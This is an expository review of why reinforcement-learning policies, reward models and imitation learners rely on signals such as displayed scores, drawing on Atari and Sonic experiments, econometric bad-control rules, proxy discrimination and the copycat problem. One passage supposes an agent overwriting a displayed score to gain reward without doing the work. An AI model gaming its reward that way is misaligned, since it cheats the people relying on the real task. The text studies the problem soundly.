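A policy's training depends on which behaviour earns more, so a reward model can output the wrong numbers and still rank behaviours correctly. For instance, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Michaud and colleagues mention another change with the same effect, which is to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted additions are summed over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The first term shrinks towards zero as T grows (if Φ is bounded), and the second is fixed before the agent acts, so no policy gains an advantage.

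Michaud and colleagues found an example in a small grid world where the agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. The reward model learned roughly "output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not", which works because an agent standing on the only goal hides it. In a version with two goals, the model's outputs were badly wrong, at about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. Reaching a goal still gave the highest output, so the resulting policy earned almost as much as one trained on the true reward. The rule would have failed completely if the world had contained an object that deleted goal blocks, because the agent would have earned reward for touching it.

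The noise in Seaquest may have been similarly harmless. Errors average out over many attempts if they are as likely to raise the prediction as to lower it, whatever the agent does. But the study did not check whether the errors were like this. Even small errors can do great damage if they swap the ranking of the best and second-best outcomes.

### Four ways of changing the score in Amidar

Policies trained by reinforcement learning can depend on a displayed score too. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied a policy for Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. Heat maps of the policy's sensitivity often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers changed the display in four ways:

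- They reset the score to 0 at intervals of 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at the same intervals.
- They picked a number from 0 to 200 and kept it on the display for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every time step.

They averaged 50 samples for the first 1,000 time steps of play. The accumulated reward differed from normal play under all four changes, typically because the agent died early. The researchers plotted the lost reward as curves, without giving totals. They single out the resets and the random numbers, which destroy the order of the scores, as the changes that degraded performance. The heat maps looked much the same throughout, so they did not reveal how the policy used the score. Researchers often rely on such maps. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers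 that used them, and only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

They offered two explanations for why the policy attends to the score. The agent may have learned to associate a rising score with higher reward, or it may use the score as an index into a lookup table of actions. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves meets the same situations at the same scores. If it always reaches a junction with 120 points and the safe turn there is left, turning left at 120 points works as well as looking for enemies.

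Neither explanation fits on its own. An agent that used the score purely as a lookup key should fail when the score never changes, because it would find the same entry every time. An agent that depended on a rising score should do badly when the score falls. If resets and random numbers did more harm than a constant or falling score, as the description suggests, the policy probably relied mostly on the board and only partly on the score. A sudden jump in the score also creates a screen unlike any the agent saw in training, which could cause mistakes by itself.

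An agent can use the score as a clock or a position marker without pursuing it, just as a train passenger can use the time to recognize their stop. The Amidar experiment can't show whether the agent pursued the score, because none of the four changes made it choose between raising the displayed number and earning real points. Hubinger's proposed test with apples and pears would force that choice. Kwon and colleagues came closer to forcing it when they flipped the rewards displayed to language models, whose results barely changed.

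Experiments on Sonic the Hedgehog provide clearer evidence that a scoreboard can guide a policy. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels and rewarded them for moving horizontally through each level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. It could not see the ground, the enemies or its own character, so it must have learned which buttons to press at each scoreboard and timer reading, which works only if the levels play out the same way each time.

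Such a policy has little basis for choosing actions in a new level. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. These gains are real but small, and the agents still earned far less than the 5,000 they reached in training. Part of the reason may be that the mask left clouds and background textures visible, and these also indicate progress because they move as the character advances.

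### What makes a learner depend on a signal

These results suggest four conditions for a policy or reward model to become dependent on a signal. The signal must be visible when the model makes its choice or prediction, carry information about the right answer, be easier to use than the feature that matters for the task, and stay reliable throughout training.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model predicts a target y, which is 1 or −1, from a task feature x = y and a displayed signal s = 3y. The signal is larger than the feature to represent that it is easier to use. The prediction is w_s·s + w_x·x, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input, so w_s always grows three times as fast as w_x. Training stops when 3w_s + w_x = 1, which gives w_s = 0.3 and w_x = 0.1.

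Nine tenths of the prediction then comes from the signal, although x alone would have been enough. If the signal is hidden by setting it to zero, the prediction shrinks to 0.1y. If the signal reverses, the prediction becomes −0.9y + 0.1y = −0.8y, which has the wrong sign.

Changing the set-up removes or reduces the dependence. If s is absent during training, its input is zero and its weight never changes. If s is unrelated to y, the updates to its weight cancel out on average. If s is smaller than x, it gets the smaller share of the weight. If s has the wrong sign in a quarter of the training examples while x is always right, only w_s = 0 and w_x = 1 give zero error, so training eventually removes the dependence. Real networks are more complicated, but Song and colleagues proved a related result for a simple linear control problem, in which gradient descent cannot remove the part of a policy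 that depends on features specific to the training level.

Seaquest and Breakout together provide the best evidence for the condition about visibility. Both games display a score, and the researchers trained both reward models in the same way, but only the Seaquest model used the score. Breakout's display changes too late to help a reward model predict the reward that caused the change, but a policy can still use the new number to choose its next action. A designer who finds that the reward model doesn't use the score therefore can't assume the same of the policy.

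The Sonic agent trained on the scoreboard alone shows how much information a display can carry. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames to show an expert's most probable action, then trained networks to predict the expert's behaviour. Control networks received random values in the same pixels. In all three games, heat maps differed clearly between the two groups, as one would expect if only the networks with real hints focused on those pixels. However, the networks learned by imitation rather than from reward, and heat maps are weaker evidence than an intervention.

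The hint pixels also suggest that ease of reading matters, since reading the expert's action from them is much simpler than working it out from the game. Seaquest suggests the same, because detecting a change in the score pixels is easier than recognising a successful shot. This is still the least certain of the four conditions, because none of these experiments made a signal harder to read while keeping its information the same. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of ease from that of informativeness.

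The evidence on reliability comes from cases where a correlation held in training and then ended. The Pong agents could use the opponent's paddle because it followed the ball in every training game, and they played worse once it stopped following the ball. In Sonic, the scoreboard was a good guide to the training levels, and agents that had never seen it did better on new levels.

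## Which observations does econometrics say to leave out?

The Sonic agents did better on new levels when they had never seen the scoreboard. Economists face a related problem when they fit a formula to data, because adding an accurate, informative variable can make their answer wrong. Econometrics, the branch of economics that deals with statistical methods, has rules about which variables to leave out. These rules apply only partly to an agent's observations, because an economist's formula and an agent's policy serve different purposes.

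### What a regression coefficient measures

A linear regression predicts an outcome Y from other variables. With one variable X, the prediction is a + bX, and analysts usually choose a and b to minimize the average squared error. The coefficient b is the difference in predicted outcome between two cases that are one unit apart in X. Adding a second variable Z makes the prediction a + bX + cZ and changes the meaning of b, which is now the difference in predicted outcome between two cases that are one unit apart in X but have the same Z.

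In *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024) regressed a measure of sales on price for 9,212 toy cars on sale at Amazon, with both variables on logarithmic scales. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient ran from −0.008 to 0.050, so expensive cars sold about as well as cheap ones, or slightly better. But a seller who raised a car's price would probably sell fewer. Cars from a famous brand or a popular television show sell better at any price, and their sellers charge more for them. The coefficient is therefore useful for predicting a car's sales from its price, but not for setting the price.

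*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls these two activities seeing and doing. Seeing corresponds to p(Y | X) and doing to p(Y | do(X)), which the coin flip separated in the brake-light example.

With plentiful data, an extra variable never makes prediction worse on new cases from the same source, because the fit can give it a coefficient of zero. But an extra variable can bias the estimate of an effect, meaning that the estimate would differ from the true effect even with unlimited data. Economists call such a variable a bad control. Leaving out a relevant variable can also bias the estimate, which is called omitted-variable bias.

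### Six variables an analyst might add

In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) work through 18 small causal graphs, asking for each whether adding Z to a regression of Y on X brings the coefficient on X closer to the average effect of X on Y. The table pairs six cases with counterparts among an agent's observations. In every counterpart except the collider's, X is how hard a bus driver brakes and Y is the damage from collisions.

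| Role of Z | Causal graph | Include Z? | Counterpart among an agent's observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | X ← Z → Y | Yes | A pedestrian in the road |
| Mediator | X → Z → Y | No, for the total effect | The bus's speed just after braking |
| Effect of the outcome | X → Y → Z | No | A score that counts the damage |
| Collider | X → Z ← Y, or the same shape through hidden causes | No | A robot's compass that wind disturbs |
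| Instrument-like variable | Z → X | No, if hidden confounders remain | A passenger's stop bell |
| Predictor of the outcome alone | Z → Y | Harmless, and often useful | A tyre-wear sensor the driver cannot see |

A pedestrian makes both braking and damage more likely, so braking can look dangerous in a record that omits pedestrians. In a linear model with every variable scaled to variance 1, a regression of damage on braking alone gives braking's true effect plus the product of the pedestrian's direct effects on braking and damage. Suppose braking changes damage by −0.3, while a pedestrian changes braking by 0.6 and damage by 0.7. The coefficient on braking is then −0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.12, which has the wrong sign. Including the pedestrian in the regression gives the true effect, −0.3.

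A mediator is a variable through which X affects Y. Braking reduces damage by lowering the speed, so comparing moments with the same speed after braking hides the benefit. If braking helps only by lowering the speed, its coefficient falls to zero. An analyst should still include the later speed if the question is whether braking helps in some other way. The speed before braking is a confounder and belongs in the regression, so whether a speedometer reading is a good control can depend on when it was taken.

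A collider is a common effect of two variables, and comparing cases with the same value of it creates a correlation between its causes. Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this with birth weight. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the reverse is true. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight. If a small baby's mother did not smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, such as a birth defect, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking. Looking only at small babies can therefore make smoking appear protective.

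Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, built a collider into the observations of a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze. The compass reading depends on both the robot's orientation, which influences how the expert steers, and the wind, which influences whether the robot reaches the goal. Nothing in the maze depends on the compass. A policy that uses the compass can learn to turn right when it points east, although this worked in the recordings only because of the wind at the time.

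The stop bell makes the driver brake but has no other connection with damage. Suppose the record omits pedestrians, so the estimated effect of braking is already biased. Braking for the bell is unrelated to danger, so it weakens the false link between braking and damage. If the analyst compares only moments with the same bell signal, pedestrians account for more of the remaining variation in braking, and the bias grows.

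Pearl's *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) shows that including Z in a linear model multiplies any existing bias by 1/(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between Z and X. If c is 0.8, the factor is about 2.8. If the true effect is −0.2 and the bias is 0.1, the coefficient is −0.1 without the bell and about 0.08 with it, so including an informative variable reverses the sign. If there is no existing bias, including Z in a linear model does not create any. In non-linear models, Pearl found that including such a variable can also reduce bias or create it.

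Controlling for a variable can amplify bias even if the variable has some influence on the outcome. In one simulation in *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adding such a control blocked a confounding path but increased total bias by about 65%. Pearl advises ranking possible controls by their importance for the outcome rather than by how well they predict the action.

Tyre wear affects damage but not the driver's braking, so including it doesn't change the expected coefficient on braking. But it makes the estimate more precise because it explains some of the variation in damage. If it explains half the variation that braking leaves unexplained, including it improves precision about as much as doubling the number of records would.

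### What happens when the score enters the regression

Let A be the amount of useful work an agent does, Y the quality of the result and S the displayed score:

Y = A + e

S = Y + g

Here e is luck in the work and g is error in the scoring. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent of A and of each other. One more unit of work raises the quality by 1, and a regression of Y on A alone correctly gives a coefficient of 1.

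Now add the score, so that the prediction is aA + sS. Substituting the two equations gives the prediction error:

Y − aA − sS = (1 − a − s)A + (1 − s)e − sg

Least squares makes this error uncorrelated with both A and S. Its covariance with A is (1 − a − s) times the variance of A. This must be zero, so a + s = 1 and the first term disappears. The score contains e + g, so the covariance of the remaining error with S is (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s. This must be zero too, so s = 0.5 and a = 0.5.

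Work is as effective as before, but its coefficient has halved because the regression now compares attempts with the same score. If one of two such attempts involved a unit less work, better luck or more generous scoring must have made up the difference. On average, each contributes half a unit. Luck improves the result but generous scoring doesn't, so the attempt with less work is only half a unit worse on average.

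Meanwhile, the prediction has become more accurate. Its error was e, with variance 1. The error is now 0.5e − 0.5g, with variance 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so a developer who selects inputs by accuracy would keep the score.

A more accurate grader makes the distortion worse. If the scoring error has variance v and luck still has variance 1, the coefficient on work is v/(1 + v) and the coefficient on the score is 1/(1 + v). With v = 0.1, the coefficient on work is only about 0.09. However, Cinelli and colleagues point out that if work has no effect at all, its coefficient is zero with or without the score, so the regression can still test whether an action does anything.

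### Where a policy differs from a regression

The figure of 0.5 is wrong for an economist who wants the effect of work, but it may do no harm for an agent. Suppose a reward model has learned to predict reward as 0.5A + 0.5S. One more unit of honest work raises A by 1 and, on average, S by 1, so the predicted reward rises by the correct amount, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

A problem arises if the agent can change the display directly. Suppose that, with the effort needed for one unit of work, the agent could instead overwrite the score and add three points to it. This would raise the predicted reward by 1.5 without improving quality, so training would push the agent towards overwriting. A reward model that sees only A would give 1 for the work and 0 for the overwriting, even though its predictions on the original records were less accurate.

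A regression also has a target that somebody states in advance, such as the effect of work on quality, whereas a policy is trained for reward. If the reward is the displayed score, overwriting the display earns reward, and removing the score from the policy's observations doesn't correct that target. Even when the target is right, a policy needs only to rank actions correctly, as with the reward models of Michaud and colleagues. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues the same for decisions in general. Halving every estimated effect preserves the ranking, but including the stop bell changed it by making braking look worse than not braking.

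The rules about bad controls therefore matter for a policy when the signal's link to the outcome will change once the policy is in use, or when the agent can alter that link. If the link is stable and the agent can't alter it, leaving the signal out can waste information.

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, found strong evidence of such waste. They took 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, trained models on some groups of people, and tested them on both those groups and new ones. In every task, models that used all available variables were more accurate on both than models restricted to probable causes of the outcome. One task was to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes. High blood pressure is partly an effect of diabetes, so it would be a bad control in a study of what causes the disease,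 but it helps predict who has it.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reproduced this result in a simulation and then reversed it. The simulated outcome depended on one causal variable and was also linked to several non-causal ones. The model with all the variables predicted better when the non-causal links stayed the same after training, but the model with only the causal variable predicted better when those links changed sign. They also questioned Nastl and Hardt's selection of causal variables, because many of these had links to the outcome that varied between groups. Hidden confounders could explain this variation. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, show that an extra variable can help in such cases by standing in for a hidden confounder that differs between groups.

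However, none of these models acts on what it observes. Predicting diabetes doesn't change anyone's blood pressure, but an agent that sees a score can often affect it. The 16 tasks therefore provide a good reason to keep signals that the agent can't influence, but they provide little evidence about whether it is safe to show the agent a score.

The maze robot shows how keeping a signal can hurt when its link does change. Tagor and colleagues trained four imitation algorithms, each with and without the compass, then changed the wind. In the medium-sized maze, the versions without the compass reached the goal in 74.1% to 90.7% of attempts, while all four versions with it reached the goal in 0.0%. In the large maze, the versions without it succeeded in 7.3% to 58.9% of attempts, and those with it again in 0.0%. Before the wind changed, three of the algorithms had earned nearly the same return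 with and without the compass, and some versions with it looked slightly better.

The loss was smaller for a simulated humanoid whose vibration sensor picked up earth tremors. In its medium-sized maze, plain behavioural cloning succeeded in 5.4% of attempts with the sensor and 10.4% without it. Tagor and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the tremors disturbing the robot's movement less than the wind did. They designed both environments and gave the algorithms the causal graph, so the experiment shows that knowing the graph is useful but doesn't show how to find it.

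Their selection rule comes from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), which adapts the regression rules to a policy that takes many actions. For each action, the rule requires a set of observations that blocks every non-causal path between that action and the outcome. Each action is checked on the assumption that the imitator will choose all later actions using its own observations. If such a set exists for every action, copying the expert's action probabilities given those observations reproduces the expert's results. In the maze, the rule keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities, and drops the compass.

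### Why correlations cannot sort the cases

All of this advice depends on the causal graph, which a record of observations doesn't contain. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) shows this difficulty with four simulated data sets of 100 points each. In the last one, Z is a collider of two hidden causes, one of which also affects X and the other Y. The compass has the same position in its graph as Z has in this one.

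| Role of Z | Correlation of X and Z | Coefficient on X without Z | Coefficient on X with Z | True total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 0.7 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Confounder | 0.7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 0.7 | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Collider of two hidden causes | 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The analyst should leave out the collider and include the confounder, but the two produce almost the same numbers. Plots of the data do not show which is which either.

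Using only measurements taken before X helps in some cases. When D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues replaced Z with such a measurement, the regression gave the correct effect in the first three data sets, but still gave 0.88 in the fourth. A designer who hides only what appears after an action would therefore leave the compass visible, along with the brake light, which is already on when the driver decides whether to keep braking.

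Selecting variables by predictive accuracy fails here, as it did in the brake light example. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (2017) shows that the resulting predictions can be arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited data.

A different system can produce exactly the same statistics as the score example. Suppose S now measures how helpful a test log is, and the agent uses the log to repair its code before anyone judges the result. More work produces a more helpful log, S = A + u, and the log improves the result, Y = 0.5A + 0.5S + w. Let u have variance 2 and w variance 0.5, with both independent of A and of each other. If all the variables are normally distributed, A, S and Y have the same joint distribution as in the score example. A regression of Y on A and S gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 in both systems, however many records the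 analyst collects.

To tell the two systems apart, a developer can raise S by one point by hand. In the first system, the quality of the result stays the same, because S is only a display. In the second, quality rises by 0.5, because the agent has a better log to work from, and hiding that log would take away something the agent needs. An economist can rarely run such an experiment on a market, but a developer can usually change what an agent sees and can often read the code that produces the signal.

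## What happens when the hidden signal can be inferred from the rest?

An agent can sometimes work out what a hidden display showed from the information it still has. In Sonic, for example, the moving clouds still indicated progress after researchers blacked out the scoreboard. The clouds were a proxy for the score, meaning they could stand in for it because the two were correlated. A formula from econometrics gives how much of a deleted variable's influence passes to its proxies.

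### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose an expert's action A depends on an observation P, which the developer keeps, and an observation S, which the developer deletes:

A = bP + cS + e

All the variables have mean 0, and e is noise that is uncorrelated with P and S. The next step splits S into a part that P predicts and a remainder r:

S = dP + r, where d = Cov(S, P) / Var(P)

This value of d makes r uncorrelated with P. Substituting for S gives

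A = (b + cd)P + (cr + e)

Nothing in the second bracket correlates with P, so a regression of A on P alone gives P a coefficient of b + cd. The extra term, cd, is the omitted-variable bias. It is the weight on S multiplied by the slope from regressing S on P. The same bias made braking look harmful in the record without pedestrians, where c = 0.7 and d = 0.6. If the developer keeps several observations, the best linear prediction of S from all of them replaces dP.

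Now suppose the policy has to learn the action T + S, where T is evidence about the task and S is an unwanted signal such as a score. T and S are independent, and each has variance 1. The policy also receives P = S + n, where n is independent noise with variance 0.25. For example, P could be the position of the clouds.

While S is available, T and S explain the action perfectly and P gets no weight, so a developer who inspected this policy might conclude that P was harmless. P has variance 1.25 and covariance 1 with S, so when S is deleted and the policy is refitted, P gets a weight of d = 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the fitted action becomes T + 0.8P. The term 0.8P has variance 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8, compared with 1 for S, so the proxy restores 80% of the variance the developer removed.

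If the variables are normally distributed, T + 0.8P is the most accurate possible prediction from T and P. A more flexible policy, such as a neural network, would therefore approach it too, given enough data.

Several weak proxies together can replace the signal almost completely. If each of k proxies has independent noise of variance 0.25, the share of the signal they restore is k/(k + 0.25), which is 89% for two proxies and 95% for five. Deleting one of the five lowers the share only to 94%.

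The task evidence can also act as a proxy. An agent that is doing well usually has a high score, so T and S will often be correlated. If their correlation is 0.5 and the rest of the example stays the same, deleting S changes the fitted action to 1.125T + 0.75P. Deleting both S and P gives 1.5T, so the policy overreacts to the evidence it was supposed to use.

### Keeping the variable in order to remove it

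Lenders, insurers and public agencies face the same problem when they must not use race, gender or age but may use variables that correlate with them, such as postcodes and credit scores. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu point out that omitting a protected attribute from an insurance pricing model does not guarantee fair prices, because the remaining variables may act as proxies. Banning every correlated variable is seldom practical. Nearly all the inputs to prediction algorithms in criminal justice correlate with race, according to the law review article *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*.

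Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a different remedy. The analyst includes the forbidden variable when estimating the model, so that variables correlated with it do not pick up its effect. To make a prediction for someone, the analyst keeps their other variables fixed and averages the model's predictions over the forbidden variable's values in the whole population. The person's own race or age then has no direct effect on the result. In a linear model, this is the same as replacing the variable with its mean.

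In the example, estimating with S included gives T and S weights of 1 and P a weight of 0. The mean of S is 0, so averaging it out leaves only T. This works better than deleting both S and P when P also has a legitimate use, as in the last column of the table, where the expert's action is T + S + 0.5P.

| Method | Fitted action when P has no use of its own | Fitted action when P deserves a weight of 0.5 |
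|---|---|---|
| Keep S | T + S | T + S + 0.5P |
| Delete S | T + 0.8P | T + 1.3P |
| Delete S and P | T | T |
| Estimate with S, then average it out | T | T + 0.5P |

Averaging S out looks poor when judged by how well it reproduces the expert's actions. In the first version of the example, it leaves an average squared error of 1, while deleting S leaves an error of 0.2. Deletion has the lower error because most of S can still be inferred from P.

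Pope and Sydnor applied their method to data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to estimate which unemployed people will run out of benefits. They found that it can eliminate proxy effects while keeping predictive accuracy that would be lost by banning the contentious variables. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission used a similar approach for a scale that predicts reoffending. It controlled for race and county while estimating the effects of other factors, then left race and county out of the scale.

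The method requires an accurate record of the hidden variable. Suppose the developer's log contains only a noisy version of S, with an error variance of 0.25. The log and P are equally good measures of S, so the regression gives each a weight of 0.44. Averaging out the logged variable leaves P's weight at 0.44. An accurate record is easier to get for the developer of a software agent than for a lender, since the developer can usually save the exact number on a display.

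S must also vary separately from its proxies. If P always equals S, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data equally well, so the data don't favour giving P a weight of zero. Near-copies cause a milder version of this problem. With 100 records and additional noise of variance 1 in the action, the standard error of P's weight is 0.2 if n has variance 0.25. If n has variance 0.0025, the standard error is 2, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

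Neural networks are especially at risk when the signal overlaps with the task evidence. If the two agree throughout training, gradient descent may teach the network to rely mostly on the signal, and averaging the signal out then leaves a policy that barely responds to the task. The Pong player that learned with the score visible played far worse when researchers masked the score, which suggests this risk is real, although masking a score is not the same as averaging over real scores.

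Finally, the model must be able to represent how the score affects the expert's actions. Suppose an expert changes tactics when the score passes 10, and the background music changes at the same moment. A linear model can't represent a sudden switch as an effect of the score, so it will attribute part of the switch to the music. Averaging out the score won't remove this error.

In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho studied Pope and Sydnor's method for food-safety inspections. They showed that using consumer data to choose which restaurants to inspect can disproportionately harm Asian establishments. They also found that the method may be limited when the groups have distinct distributions of the other predictors, because the model has to extrapolate. Common machine-learning techniques made the problem worse. For a game-playing agent, averaging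 over the score would require the policy's output for combinations such as a score of 20 on the opening screen. If the network never saw such a combination in training, its output could be almost anything.

### The copycat problem

A policy trained to imitate an expert can infer its previous action even when that action is not one of its inputs. Wen and colleagues use the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then presses the throttle, so a policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only in the frame where the light changes. If the policy sees the last two camera frames, it can work out the previous action from the car's movement between them. When driving on its own, it would stay stopped after the light turned green, because its previous action would always be braking.

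Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They argue that it arises when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and past actions are easy to recover from the observation history. Deleting the action label changes neither condition. Deleting the history would eliminate the second, but it would also discard information about how fast things are moving, which a single frame doesn't show.

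The researchers tested this on six simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The policies received joint positions but not velocities, so they needed at least two successive observations to tell how the robot was moving. The researchers measured copying by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its error was lower for the cloned policies than for the experts in all six tasks (0.00107 versus 0.00860 in Hopper). One cloned walker repeated the same right-knee movement until it fell over, and some cloned policies for HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

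Their remedy uses three networks. An encoder converts the observations into a list of features, a decoder chooses an action from the features, and an adversary tries to predict the expert's previous action from them. The encoder and decoder are trained to minimize

error in the action − α × (adversary's error) + λ × (information in the features)

while the adversary is trained to minimize its own error. The constants α and λ set the strength of the last two terms. The final term, an information bottleneck, adds noise to the features and charges a price for each bit that gets through.

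The previous action and the right next action have much in common, so removing everything about the previous action would also remove information the agent needs. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct current action. Since this already gives the adversary whatever the two actions share, the encoder can keep that information without helping the adversary. When a traffic light turns green, for example, the current action is "throttle" and the previous one was "brake". Features that still reveal the braking help the adversary, so training removes them.

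The table shows the average reward over five training runs.

| Task | Latest observation only | Latest two observations | Two observations, with the adversary and bottleneck | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
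| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

History helped in five of the six tasks even with copying, so withholding it would have been the wrong remedy. Removing the excess information about the previous action then improved the result in all six. An adversary without access to the current action helped much less, and in Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah the reward was about the same as with no remedy.

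Randomly dropping past observations during training, known as dropout, did not help much either. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes an earlier driving system that used dropout to hide the car's past positions in half the training examples. In Wen and colleagues' tests, dropout scored below plain cloning in five tasks and only slightly above it in Humanoid. The misleading information in these tasks was spread across many inputs, and Wen and colleagues suggest that dropout suits cases where it is in just one.

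As in the driving experiments, better prediction did not mean better behaviour. In Hopper, the version with the adversary but no bottleneck had more than ten times the plain clone's error in predicting the expert's next action, yet it scored 683 against the clone's 293. The method still left the humanoid far below its expert, and Wen and colleagues report that the improvement in tasks with camera images was not yet significant.

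### Do newer robot policies still copy?

Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of movements. Older regression policies output a single best guess. Torne, Tang and colleagues compared the two on three simulated tasks in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025). They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, then divided the network's error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's actions. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's, which is a sign of a copycat policy.

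The regression policies still had ratios above 1. The diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, with action sequences roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's. Yet across a wider set of six simulated tasks, the diffusion policies were the ones whose performance clearly dropped when they received a history, so copying the previous action can't explain that drop. They may still rely on other misleading correlations, because the ratio measures only how well one action predicts the next.

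Torne and colleagues took almost the opposite approach to Wen and colleagues, training the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones so that it would retain more information about the past ones. This brought the ratio close to the expert's. Performance improved by more than 60% on average over diffusion policies with the same history but no such training, and by more than 30% over those without a history. Whether it helps to remove or add information about past actions can thus depend on the kind of policy.

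Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* that long histories were less harmful than earlier work had suggested. They trained nearly 200 policies, varying the task, amount of data, network design and history length. In a simple lifting task, a longer history did no harm regardless of the amount of data. In two harder tasks that did not need memory, it hurt performance when demonstrations were scarce, but less so as the researchers added more. One common network design failed in many cases where another worked well.

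Agarwal and colleagues also built a task in which a robot pushes a block to the centre of a table and later returns it to its starting place. When trained on few demonstrations, the policies with long histories did badly. But those that managed to push the block back to one of the possible places usually chose the correct one, so the problem was pushing the block, not remembering where it started. The researchers speculate that such policies overfit to small data sets and then make errors that lead them into unfamiliar situations.

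A physical robot trained on 100 demonstrations and given a history of 92 time steps reached a high success rate on the marshmallow task. Adding a history had hurt Sobol Mark and colleagues' robot on the same task, but the robots and surroundings differed, so the network design may not explain the whole change. Agarwal and colleagues also found that part of Torne and colleagues' improvement came from freezing the image-processing network. They note that nobody has rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

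According to *DSSP* (2026), which proposes a way to compress a robot's whole history, most existing robot policies act on the current observation or a short window of recent ones. Such policies have little history from which to infer a hidden signal.

### Predicting the hidden signal from what remains

To measure how much of a hidden signal is still available, a developer can record the signal, remove it from the observations, and train a separate model to predict it from what is left. The developer then measures this model's accuracy on new episodes. In the T + S example, the best prediction of S is 0.8P, which explains 80% of the variance in S.

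The predictor should receive everything the policy receives, including any history, because an action that can't be inferred from one frame may be inferable from two. Its error should also be compared with a sensible baseline. Wen and colleagues ran a version of this check on their policies' internal features in Hopper, predicting the previous action from the features and the current action. The error was 0.00038 for plain cloning and 0.00597 with their adversary (and no bottleneck). Predicting from the current action alone gave an error of 0.00500, about the same as with the adversary, so the features from the adversarially trained policy added essentially nothing that this predictor could use.

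If the hidden signal can be predicted accurately from the remaining data, deleting it has left the information in place, though the policy may not use it. Scholars disagree about what makes something a proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) finds that existing definitions are based variously on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions. For linear models, *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson) requires a proxy to be both associated with the hidden variable and influential on the model's output. It measures association by the squared correlation between part of the model and the hidden variable, and influence by that part's variance divided by the variance of the whole output.

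In the policy T + 0.8P, the term 0.8P has an association of 0.8 with S and an influence of 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. After Pope and Sydnor's averaging, P still predicts S equally well, but its influence is 0. The reconstruction check therefore gives the same result for both policies, although only the first acts on the proxy. Testing inputs one at a time can also miss a proxy. Yeom and colleagues show that two inputs that each pass alone can fail when combined.

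High accuracy in predicting the hidden signal may also come from evidence that the agent needs. A chess position reveals a good deal about who is winning, but the agent has to see the board to play. Even a difference in outputs between high and low values of the hidden variable is weak evidence of misuse. Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, predicted whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills from their assets, debts and income, leaving out education. Among people who did pay, the less educated were still less likely to be classified as creditworthy. Reich attributes this gap to imperfect predictions, which shrink towards an average that is lower for a group whose financial data look worse. The gap can arise even if education has no effect of its own.

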